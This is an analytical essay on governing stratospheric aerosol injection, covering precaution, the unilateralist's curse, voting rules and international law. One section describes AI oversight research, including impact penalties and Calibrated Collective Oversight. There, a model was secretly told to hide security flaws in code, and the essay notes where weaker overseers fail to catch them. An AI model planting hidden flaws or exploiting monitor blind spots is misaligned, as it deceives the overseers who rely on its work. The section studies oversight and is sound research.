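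Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, take the opposite view. Courts and governments normally apply precaution when the present situation is safe and someone proposes a risky change, but both using SRM and doing without it are risky. Davies and Vinders accept that cutting emissions would be the safest course, but they want governments to consider the risk that it will not happen. They argue that European Union law requires decision makers to survey the evidence on every option, including doing without SRM, and then make a political choice that they review as knowledge improves. In their view, a permanent decision either way would be irrational and unlawful.

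The article appeared before the court opinions of 2025 and covers only EU law, so it does not refute the legal claims about international law. But its factual premise is hard to dispute. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreeing on its main decision, and the draft did not mention fossil fuels. According to the University of Amsterdam, Aarti Gupta, one of Wewerinke-Singh's co-authors, draws the opposite lesson from this failure, which is that people should be warier of those who use an "inevitable" overshoot to promote SRM.

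Gupta's concern could still justify non-use if developing SRM would itself weaken emission cuts. In that case, research would help create the emergency it was meant to prepare for. Davies and Vinders think this possibility belongs in the survey of risks, but they find no consensus on how likely it is. They compare rejecting research on these grounds to refusing to study a new lung cancer treatment in case it discourages people from giving up smoking. The comparison is imperfect because smokers mostly endanger themselves, whereas a country that kept burning coal because it expected SRM would endanger everyone.

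On this evidence, Davies and Vinders have the stronger argument for counting the harm from warming, since a test that leaves it out could approve the more dangerous choice. Counting that harm does not show that anyone should deploy SAI, because it may still be smaller than the harm from a failed programme, which nobody can yet measure.

The disagreement also explains why expected value and precaution can give different answers. An expected-value calculation only compares options, so its result doesn't depend on which option people treat as the baseline. A precautionary rule treats the harm from acting more strictly than the harm from not acting, so its result can depend on what counts as "not acting".

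### Formulas that penalise large or irreversible effects

AI researchers face the same question when they try to build cautious systems. An AI system that pursues a badly specified goal may cause damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The designers can penalize the system for changing the world too much, instead of listing every kind of damage.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an action for making future states harder to reach. Let R(x, s) measure how easily the system can get from situation x to state s, from 0 for never to 1 for at once. If the action leads to situation x, and a chosen baseline such as doing nothing leads to situation b, the penalty is:

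average over all states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s))

Suppose there are four possible future states, each with a reachability of 0.8 if the system does nothing. An action that rules out one of them and leaves the others unchanged has a penalty of 0.8/4, or 0.2. The system cannot reduce this penalty by making new states reachable.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), developed by Turner and colleagues, measures how an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its formula. If Qᵢ is the best score the system could achieve on goal i after an action, then:

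penalty = sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(baseline)|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty / scale

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. The scale can be the total of the baseline scores. Suppose the system could score 10 on each of three goals after doing nothing, but 10, 7 and 12 after the action. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 2, or 5, and the scale is 30. If the action's reward is 4, the adjusted reward is 2 when λ is 12 (4 − 12 × 5/30) but −1 when λ is 30, so the more cautious system would do nothing. The rise from 10 to 12 also counts against the action, which discourages the system from gaining abilities it does not need.

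AUP requires calculating the best achievable score for every goal, which is rarely possible outside small simulated worlds. It also does not show how large λ should be.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the achievable scores with ratings from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI systems. Each overseer rates the proposed action and a cautious baseline action. With qᵢ as the rating from overseer i, the method chooses the action with the highest value of:

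U(action) − λ × sum over all overseers of |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline)|

U is the stronger system's own score for the action. The overseers only have to rate a dangerous action differently from the baseline, not agree on what would be best.

CCO adjusts its own caution. After each action, people or another system record a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

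α is the average loss people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which is how the method holds the long-run rate of harmful actions to one in 20.

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated the solutions without knowing what to look for. The baseline was the lowest-effort solution, which never contained a planted flaw.

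| Method | Problems where the chosen solution had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept flaws near or below the target, but with a 5% target, the system solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight. Even at the strictest setting, about four flawed solutions got through.

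CCO reduced performance less in a text adventure game in which players face moral choices. With a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average game score did not fall. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess to the games being short.

The method depends heavily on what the overseers notice. Suppose the stronger system scores a harmful action at most 1 point higher than the baseline. If the overseers' ratings of the action and the baseline differ by a total of 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to block the action. If they differ by only 0.01, λ has to reach 100. If every overseer shares the proposer's mistake about clouds and rates the action exactly like the baseline, no value of λ will block it.

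### When doing nothing also changes the world

All these formulas compare an action with a baseline, and CCO's guarantee assumes that the baseline causes no loss. On a warming planet, every option causes some loss, including doing nothing.

Suppose the Earth is 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and would reach 2.5°C in 50 years without SAI, while a proposed programme would hold it at 1.5°C. If the baseline is the future without SAI, the programme changes the temperature by 1°C and refusing it changes nothing. If the baseline is today's climate, the reverse is true. The same formula therefore penalises the programme under the first baseline and refusal under the second. Neither baseline is neutral, so someone has to choose between them, and this is the same choice that divides the two sides over precaution.

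Another problem with CCO is that its penalty measures the size of a difference and ignores its direction. An overseer that rates the programme far better than unchecked warming adds as much to the penalty as one that rates it far worse. With enough caution, the system would choose unchecked warming even if every overseer preferred the programme.

Overman and Bayati faced a mild form of this problem in the adventure game, which had no option to do nothing. They used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that minimum. This is sensible when someone can count the violations in every option, but for SAI it would require a reliable forecast of harm, which the overseers lack.

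The right baseline would also change after deployment. Before a programme begins, the cautious action is to inject nothing. Once the particles are masking a degree of warming, an AI operator whose baseline is "stop all flights" would cut flights as its overseers grew more worried, moving towards a termination shock. People would have to decide in advance when to switch to a safer baseline, such as the last injection pattern they had approved.

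### An average that permits a catastrophe

CCO comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the average loss. Let λ* be the level of caution at which the system always chooses the baseline, and λ₀ the level at which it starts. After n decisions:

average loss ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the system faces. If λ* is 1.5, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.3 and α is 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 6/n. For a programme with 600 monthly decisions it is 0.06, which would allow the maximum loss in up to 36 of those months. For the first six decisions the bound is above 1, the largest possible loss, so the system could cause a catastrophe with its first action and still satisfy the guarantee.

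Starting with more caution only postpones the problem, because every harmless action lowers λ and the system gradually becomes bolder until something goes wrong. This is reasonable for software flaws, which engineers can find and repair. With a planetary intervention, the first serious error might be impossible to undo, and 19 harmless decisions afterwards would not make up for it. Setting α to zero would stop λ from falling, but unless people made the system cautious enough at the start to block every harmful action, it would still learn to be more cautious only by causing harm.

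The method also requires measurements of the harm it has caused. If these arrive up to D decisions late, the 1 inside the brackets becomes 1 + D. An effect on regional rainfall that took 30 years to detect would arrive 360 monthly decisions late. Over 600 months, this delay would raise the bound from 0.06 to 0.66, which is too weak to be reassuring.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions. In an SAI programme, CCO might help supervise small monthly adjustments within limits that people had already approved, if someone could measure the harm quickly. But the decision to begin is made only once, so there are no repeated decisions over which to average the harm.

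## The risk that one party acts alone

Careful rules for deciding on a cooling programme help only if every party that could start one follows them. If several governments can each act alone, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the Earth with sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and one goes ahead because it thinks the benefits exceed the costs. Every nation wants what is best for the world, and their estimates may be right on average, but the highest of twenty estimates will usually be too high. The unilateralist's curse is that when many parties can each act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to act.

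If N parties each have an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful plan to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each state has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of ten states errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For twenty states it is 64%. The 5% is an illustration, and the true figure would depend on how harmful the plan was and how good the evidence was.

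A government that knows about the curse can require a higher estimated benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a simple case in which the typical error in an estimate is as large as the typical difference between plans. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit is more than 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least as large as the error. Real governments would rarely have such exact numbers, so the paper also proposes a "principle of conformity", under which parties make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to existing laws or hold a majority vote. Letting one arbitrarily chosen party decide for everyone would also remove the bias towards action, though the paper does not recommend it.

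They also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Many people now admire those who defied their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The rabbits are a closer parallel to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) than Ellsberg's leak, because they spread across land whose owners had no say, and nobody could call them back.

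The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If each of ten states has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a good plan, and any one of them can block it, the chance that at least one does is also 40%. Giving every state a veto would therefore replace the risk that one state carries out a bad plan with the risk that one state blocks a good one.

### Ten governments with the same AI adviser

Bostrom and colleagues do not consider AI advisers, so extending their model to cover such advisers is an inference rather than a published result. Suppose all ten governments ask the same AI system about a harmful plan and follow its answer, and the system endorses 5% of harmful plans. The table gives the chance that the plan goes ahead.

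| How the ten states judge the plan | If any state can act alone | If six of the ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges for itself | 40% | 0.0003% |
| Five follow the same AI and five judge for themselves | 26% | 1.1% |
| All ten follow the same AI | 5% | 5% |

When any one of ten states can act alone, sharing an AI adviser makes the world safer, because only one judgement can go wrong instead of ten. But sharing an adviser also makes a majority vote among those states almost useless for catching errors, because all ten votes rest on that one judgement. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

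Relying on the same AI would also change how states respond to a mistake. When ten states judge independently and at least one is wrong, exactly one is wrong in nearly four cases out of five, and the other nine have reason to object. When all ten rely on the same AI, they make the mistake together, so nobody objects and the threat of sanctions offers no protection.

Governments would not follow an AI system this mechanically, and they already share some errors because they rely on the same climate models. Buying from different AI companies would help only if the systems made different mistakes, and panels of AI models often make the same ones. A more useful precaution would be for each government to have its own scientists record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that any disagreement would at least be visible.

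### The party that wants the most cooling

Governments that agreed on every forecast could still want different temperatures. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) calls the result a free-driver problem. Cooling the planet is cheap compared with cutting emissions, so the country that wants the most cooling can set the level for all, and the world does too much. This is the opposite of the free-rider problem with emissions cuts, where the high cost tempts countries to rely on the efforts of others and the world does too little.

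Suppose ten countries with equal populations prefer different amounts of cooling, from 0.1°C to 1°C in steps of 0.1°C. If each can add particles and none can remove them, the planet ends up with 1°C of cooling, which is more than nine of the ten wanted.

Weitzman assumes that too much cooling does more harm than too little. Let λ be the loss for each degree of cooling above a country's preferred level and 1 − λ the loss for each degree below it. Weitzman proves that the level with the smallest total loss wins under a voting rule that requires a share λ of the votes to raise the level of cooling and only 1 − λ to lower it.

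Weitzman suggests a λ of 3/4, "somewhat arbitrarily". In the example, eight of the ten countries would vote to raise the cooling from 0.2°C to 0.3°C, which is enough, but only seven would vote to go on to 0.4°C, so the level settles at 0.3°C. With these preferences, the total loss is about 0.9 under the vote, compared with 1.4 under a ban on cooling and 3.4 at the level the free driver would choose.

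The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that every country suffers the same loss per degree. The rule also makes cooling easy to reduce, which is sensible at the start of a programme but dangerous later. Once the particles were masking a degree of warming, countries with a quarter of the votes could order a cut large enough to cause a termination shock, unless the rule also limited how fast cooling could be reduced. Weitzman proposes giving countries votes in proportion to their populations, and admits he has no good answer to why they would agree to be bound by the result.

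### Retaliation and counter-geoengineering

The free-driver model leaves out how other countries might respond. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* lists economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. It argues that a rational government would probably look for partners instead of acting alone, because it would face the penalties immediately, while the benefits would take years to appear and would be shared by the whole world.

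History suggests that such pressure can be slow to work. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France and China did not join them. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) recounts how protests, lawsuits and American technical help eventually led both to move their tests underground, France in 1974 and China in 1980. Opponents of a cooling programme would have to act early, because after 11 or 17 years it could be masking so much warming that nobody would want it to stop suddenly.

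Countries could also cancel the cooling by releasing a warming agent. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, models this as a contest between two blocs, one wanting a cooler planet and the other a warmer one. Each bloc's loss is:

(preferred temperature − actual temperature)² + z × (own intervention² + other bloc's intervention²)

The number z measures how risky both blocs think geoengineering is. In Lehmann's example, z is 1, and one bloc wants 2°C of cooling while the other wants 1°C of warming. Without an agreement, the first cools by 1.67°C and the second warms by 1.33°C. These interventions mostly cancel out, so the planet cools by only 0.33°C. If the blocs agreed on that temperature and split the work, they would need only a ninth of the total intervention. The loss would fall from 7.3 to 2.8 for the first bloc and from 6.3 to 1.8 for the second.

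Either bloc could gain temporarily by breaking the agreement, but both would then return to the contest permanently. Lehmann finds that agreements are less stable when the blocs see geoengineering as riskier. Blocs that fear it more would intervene less even without an agreement, so they have less to lose if the agreement collapses. Working through the equations suggests that this effect is modest. A bloc will keep to the most stable agreement if it gives the next period at least z/(3z + 2) as much weight as the present one. This threshold is 20% when z is 1 and 27% when z is 3, and it never exceeds a third.

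These results favour cooperation, but Lehmann assumes that each bloc can immediately detect when the other cheats, and warns that the incentives would change radically if it could not. Lehmann also models a contest between rival blocs as costly but orderly. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* cites research suggesting that the ability to counteract cooling would make unilateral deployment less likely, but at the risk of "dangerous brinkmanship".

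In a mild example from the Cold War, the US Air Force sponsored a plan in the early 1960s to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. According to Horton and colleagues, the Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt by sending needles in the opposite direction. The Americans evidently did not believe the threat and launched anyway in 1963. The Soviets responded with a letter to the United Nations, but a dispute over rainfall might escalate further.

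### Who could carry out a large programme

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reported that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Horton and colleagues argue this in detail. They consider a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by 2050, which they regard as unwise but useful for working out who could manage it. The programme would need one to ten million tonnes of sulfur a year and between just under a hundred and several hundred specialised aircraft, which do not yet exist.

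They conclude that ten countries could develop such a fleet: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. This list may be too long if each country had to work entirely alone. They list no leading engine maker in India, Brazil or Canada, and no manufacturer of whole aircraft in the United Kingdom or Japan.

Most of the ten would also struggle to resist determined opposition. India's large drug industry, for example, relies on ingredients from China, which could stop supplying them. Horton and colleagues think that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, and that nobody can know in advance whether either could stop the other. If only those two could act alone, and each had the same 5% chance of misjudging a harmful plan, the risk of at least one misjudging it would fall from 40% to about 10%.

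That is reassuring only if the two governments are cautious. In 2025, Horton and colleagues wrote that neither had an official position and that their policymakers seemed to know little about the subject. By November 2026, *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar 2026) described both as starting to treat atmospheric intervention as a matter of national security. Lazard also sees states and companies increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. The unilateralist's curse leaves out this motive because it assumes that everyone is acting for the common good.

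Companies and rich individuals would also struggle to obtain aircraft, because manufacturers depend so heavily on their home governments that they would be very unlikely to build a cooling fleet without at least tacit approval. Small balloons would avoid the need for aircraft, and Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* explores how private groups might use large numbers of them. But if each balloon carried 1 kg, delivering even one million tonnes of sulfur a year would take a billion balloons annually.

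No one could keep a large programme secret, either. In Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*, Wake Smith, one of Horton's co-authors, points out that even the first year of a gradual programme would involve 4,000 unusually high flights by aircraft the size of airliners. SRM360's *Security Primer 1* (2026) adds that outsiders would probably notice the preparations years earlier, much as they can notice a country enriching uranium for a bomb.

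The estimate of ten countries applies only to a large and rapid programme. The stratosphere is lower near the poles, and Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reports that modified existing aircraft could reach it there. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that more countries might be able to start a smaller one, which could slightly affect the whole planet without alarming the superpowers. Once it was running, governments might become more or less willing to expand it.

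### What capable AI would change

An AI system would lower the barrier to acting alone less than it might seem, because much of the expertise is already available. According to Lehmann, how to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection is "essentially public knowledge", and sulfur is cheap and easy to buy. The scarce resources are aircraft, engines, airfields in both hemispheres and the power to withstand retaliation. An AI system might speed up the design of a new aircraft, but a country would still need factories to build a hundred of them and would have to fly them for years where everyone could see.

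AI would make more difference to a small programme using modified aircraft, because lack of expertise is a larger part of the obstacle. If AI raised the number of parties able to start one from ten to thirty, the chance that at least one misjudged a harmful plan would rise from 40% to 79%, again assuming that each party has an independent 5% chance of error. Better advice could also prevent some crude mistakes, such as injecting particles in only one hemisphere, which would shift the tropical rains. AI help might reduce the damage done by a party that was going to act anyway, but a hesitant party might use it to convince itself to act.

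Horton and colleagues warn that their list may be too short if someone invents a way to deliver the particles without the established aircraft makers. An AI system that found such a way would change the analysis far more than one that wrote a better plan for the existing method.

### The iron release off Haida Gwaii

One small group has already carried out an unauthorised intervention in the ocean. In July 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation used a fishing boat to put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, a few hundred kilometres west of Canada's Haida Gwaii islands. The company belonged to the village of Old Massett and was working with Russ George, an American businessman. They hoped the iron would feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, allowing the company to sell carbon credits. Villagers had voted to fund the project, but the Canadian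 government had not approved it.

Satellite images showed a large plankton bloom in the area that August. Most of the world heard about the release only in October, when *The Guardian* reported it. Canadian officials investigated and searched the company's offices the following March, too late to stop the release. Supporters later credited the iron with large salmon catches in 2013, but salmon numbers vary so much from year to year that no one could establish the cause from a single release.

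Satellites could detect the plankton bloom, but their images could not show who had caused it or whether they had permission. Officials could also be months late in responding to a single flight carrying particles into the stratosphere, although one flight would have a negligible effect on the climate. A programme large enough to cool the planet would need flights year after year, giving other governments the time to intervene that Canada did not have in 2012. But penalties like those that came so late after the Haida Gwaii bloom would deter a government acting alone only if it expected them before its first flight.

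## Who has the authority to approve an intervention

Canadian officials could investigate the Haida Gwaii release because a Canadian company carried it out. No government has jurisdiction over the whole atmosphere, and no international body has clear authority to approve stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) on behalf of everyone it would affect. Existing law gives countries more ways to object to a programme than to authorise one.

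### What existing law says

The table lists the main legal measures, including two failed proposals at the United Nations.

| Measure | What it covers | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity convention decision (2010) | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Nobody, because it only invites governments to act | Parties reaffirmed it in 2024 |
| London Protocol amendment (2013) | Geoengineering at sea, beginning with ocean fertilisation | Countries that accept it, once enough have done so | Not in force as of 2025 |
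| Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD (1977) | Hostile use of techniques that alter the environment | Its parties, including the United States, Russia and China | In force since 1978 |
| UN Environment Assembly proposals (2019 and 2024) | Gathering information about geoengineering | Nobody | Sponsors withdrew both before a vote |
| US state bans | Releasing substances to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight | Anyone in the state | Tennessee passed one in 2024, Florida and Louisiana in 2025 |

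A 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity comes closest to a worldwide rule on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, as long as there is no effective global system of control, governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and people have properly considered the risks. The parties therefore treated control and scientific evidence as separate requirements, so the control requirement would remain unmet even if an AI system supplied all the science.

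The decision exempts small studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and have assessed the possible effects beforehand. Whether an open-air balloon flight counts as a controlled setting is debatable.

Campaigners often call the decision a moratorium. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, reject that description because the parties "invited" governments to act, whereas a binding text would have said that governments "shall" act. The United States, where much of the research takes place, has never joined the convention. Jinnah and Dove are right that the decision isn't legally binding, but a government can still suffer politically if it ignores a request that governments keep repeating.

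The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have reaffirmed their 2010 decision several times. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) reported that they did so in Cali, Colombia. A draft for their next conference, the Convention's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2025), would have reaffirmed it again. That conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions. Another reaffirmation would not make the 2010 text binding.

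The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, has a stricter rule that is not yet in force. In 2013, the year after the Haida Gwaii release, its parties adopted an amendment that would require them to prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless carried out under a permit. Two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had. The amendment concerns material placed in the sea, so it would not cover aircraft releasing particles into the stratosphere.

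ENMOD is binding, but it prohibits only military or other hostile uses and explicitly does not restrict peaceful ones. If a government cooled the planet to protect its own farmers and dried out a neighbour's fields as a result, it could say it meant no harm. The neighbour could complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each block action.

At the UN Environment Assembly, governments failed to agree even on collecting information about geoengineering. In 2019, Switzerland and ten other countries proposed an assessment of the science, the risks and possible ways to govern it. They withdrew the proposal after disagreements over issues that included the meaning of precaution. In 2024, negotiators cut a similar proposal down to a request for a report on how to set up a public store of information, and that failed too. Jinnah and Dove report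 that delegates argued over whether to study benefits as well as risks. The African Group voiced "serious concerns" about the technology, but also proposed a scientific group with balanced regional representation. Lazard confirmed in November 2026 that the assembly had adopted neither proposal.

Jinnah and Dove trace the American state bans to the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which falsely holds that aircraft are already secretly spraying harmful substances. Tennessee's legislators still had the authority to pass their ban, because authority does not depend on being right about the facts. The ban applies to genuine researchers in the state, but it cannot stop particles released elsewhere from drifting over Tennessee.

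Other treaties apply to particular kinds of harm. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, summarise work by Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta, who found that existing institutions cover damage to the ozone layer, biodiversity, security and human rights. They conclude that the law has fewer gaps than people often claim, and that its main weaknesses are the familiar ones of patchy membership and poor enforcement. But these rules mostly help restrict SAI and do not provide a procedure for approving it.

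### A balloon flight in Sweden

Harvard's SCoPEx balloon project showed that a scientific review can settle little about consent. The flight its researchers planned for 2021 would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing anything.

In 2019, Harvard appointed an independent committee to advise on whether the experiment should go ahead and under what conditions. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was due to launch the balloon from the far north of Sweden, where the Indigenous Sami people live. In February 2021, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter to the committee. According to Dialogue Earth's *Who should govern solar geoengineering?*, they warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from SAI and of serious problems in the project's decision-making. The company cancelled the flight the following month.

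The Saami Council's letter objected to what the research might lead to, so the committee could not have answered it by showing that the balloon was safe. The Sami had no formal right to block the flight. It was cancelled because the company that controlled the launch site listened to them, and a less cautious company could have gone ahead.

Harvard ended the project in March 2024, citing problems with public engagement as well as technical ones. The committee left a framework for judging experiments on their safety, scientific merit, finances, legality and engagement with society. It also warned that governing one experiment at a time is "extremely challenging" and should happen only where no more centralised system exists. It said the rules should be in place long before researchers finalise their plans.

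An earlier British project, SPICE, had a more formal procedure. Before its researchers could spray a little water from a hose attached to a tethered balloon, they had to satisfy a panel on five criteria, including safety, communication and engagement with the public. The panel had several academics and one representative of a non-governmental organisation, and the public bodies funding the project had the final say. The project's leader cancelled the test, partly because of concerns about a patent involving a member of the team. In both projects, scientists and their institutions controlled the formal steps, while opponents had to rely on public pressure.

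Francis and Lenzi (also summarised by Alemanno and Sugiyama) argue that people need a say over a whole research programme rather than a single experiment. This fits the Swedish case, where the Saami Council was mainly concerned about the programme. But it also makes consent much harder to organise. If people have a claim because of where the research might lead, then everyone on Earth has one, including a rice farmer in Bangladesh, and researchers cannot consult them all before a balloon test.

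Someone must also decide who speaks for a community. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), an American non-profit, held a discussion of this problem at a conference in Reykjavik in October 2026. *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by DSG staff, reports that participants asked what real consent would look like and how communities could influence decisions before research began. It adds that there is no single Arctic perspective.

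Some governments that oppose an intervention might accept it if they were asked for consent. Mexico announced a ban on large-scale solar geoengineering in January 2023, after the start-up Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide there without the government's knowledge. At the UN Environment Assembly a year later, Mexico condemned experiments that lacked the consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities. Jinnah and Dove take this to mean that Mexico's opposition is conditional.

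### Non-use, public research and multi-state control

More than 500 people have signed an open letter asking governments to jointly rule out solar geoengineering. Governments would agree not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international institutions. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign argues that the current international system cannot govern deployment "fairly and effectively". African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in August 2023.

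The failed UN proposals support the campaign's view of the international system. A ban on all deployment would also be easier to police than a limit on the amount of cooling, because inspectors would not have to decide whose particles exceeded the limit. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors are right that taking part in a discussion is not the same as having the power to decide, and this point does not depend on their legal argument about precaution.

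But a non-use agreement would also be a decision on behalf of the whole world. People who might have benefited from cooling would have to accept that decision, including some in poor countries that did little to cause the warming. Other academics most resisted the demand to keep the technology out of international assessments, because governments would then know less about something a rival might use.

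Supporters of publicly overseen research want to learn more while leaving the decision on deployment open. The main public funder is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes its £56.8 million programme, which pays for work on governance as well as the science. In February 2026, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) announced a Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform with DSG and other partners, which they planned to launch in July.

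Institutions that join the platform would disclose their research plans and funding, and could ask outside scientists to review the work. They would be expected to seek free, prior and informed consent from Indigenous or other communities directly affected by their research. The partners also plan rules on liability. ARIA intends to work towards becoming the first institution to adopt the platform's principles.

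Such a system could have brought the Sami into the discussion earlier. But it is voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out, and the partners say it will neither authorise nor prohibit research. Public funding also doesn't settle which country's public should have a say, because a British agency answers to British ministers while the knowledge it produces could affect the monsoon in India.

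In *From Particles to Policy*, a paper from the reflective-particle start-up Stardust, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) expect states to authorise, finance and oversee any lasting programme jointly. They suggest that states could coordinate several national fleets or appoint a single operator. The paper describes deployment as premature. It proposes measurements that a system of governance could use, but says that it does not propose such a system.

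States would agree on a permitted range for the particles' radiative forcing, and this range could vary by place and over time. Any state with suitable instruments could measure the particle layer and calculate whether the forcing was within the range. Each particle would carry a secret signature from its factory, in addition to the batch marker that Stardust had already proposed. Someone who copied the marker would still have to match the signature, which only the coordinating authority and approved laboratories would know. All monitoring data would go into a public database.

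This would make it much harder for a participant to cheat unnoticed. Yahav and colleagues would judge compliance by forcing rather than by the weather, because droughts are so difficult to trace to a programme. The drawback is that an operator could obey every rule and pass the audit while the rains failed in another country. States would also have to choose the permitted range, and their interests conflict over what it should be. The system also depends on engineered particles of the kind Stardust wants to sell, so governments should get independent advice before accepting that ordinary sulfate is unsuitable.

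### Voting on a plan with winners and losers

Any form of joint control needs a way to reach decisions. In a hypothetical example, ten countries with equal populations must approve or reject a plan to cool the planet by half a degree. The table shows, on a common scale, what each country would gain or lose compared with having no programme. We assume for now that the forecasts are correct.

| Countries | Effect on each | Combined effect |
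|---|---|---|
| Six hot countries, which would have fewer deadly heatwaves | +3 | +18 |
| Two cooler countries, which would benefit slightly | +1 | +2 |
| One dry farming country, which would lose some rain | −4 | −4 |
| One monsoon country, whose rains would often fail | −10 | −10 |

The total is +6. Under **majority vote**, the plan passes eight to two, and it would also pass under the three-quarters rule that Weitzman proposed. It would still pass if the monsoon country stood to lose 100, which would make the total −84, because a vote counts how many countries lose, not how much they lose. If votes were weighted by population and most people lived in the two losing countries, the plan would fail.

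Under **unanimity**, either losing country can block the plan, which gives both bargaining power. The eight winners gain a total of 20 and would need to pay 14 to cover the losses, so a deal could leave every country better off. However, any of the ten could refuse to sign unless it received most of the remaining 6. The losers would also have to trust the winners to keep paying for as long as the cooling lasted.

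A **veto for those most affected** lets the monsoon country stop the plan, which protects it from being sacrificed for small gains elsewhere. But it is hard to decide who qualifies. If one of the hot countries stood to gain 12 instead of 3, it would be affected more than the monsoon country, so it could reasonably ask for the power to veto a refusal. The rule also gives great power to whoever makes the forecast. A proposer that wrongly predicted steady rains would both mislead the monsoon country's government and remove its veto. It would be safer to grant vetoes according to how heavily people depend on the monsoon, because observers can establish that without predicting the effects of SAI.

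With **expert delegation**, the decision depends on the experts' instructions. Experts told to maximise the total would approve the plan, while experts told to prevent any country from losing more than 5 would reject it, even if both groups agreed on every number in the table.

For the decision to begin, requiring a large majority and giving the most exposed countries a veto seems the most defensible of these options. It would block some plans that would do good overall, but it would not force the worst losses on a country that had refused them. Later in the programme, the veto should let an exposed country demand a gradual phase-out but not an immediate stop, which could cause termination shock.

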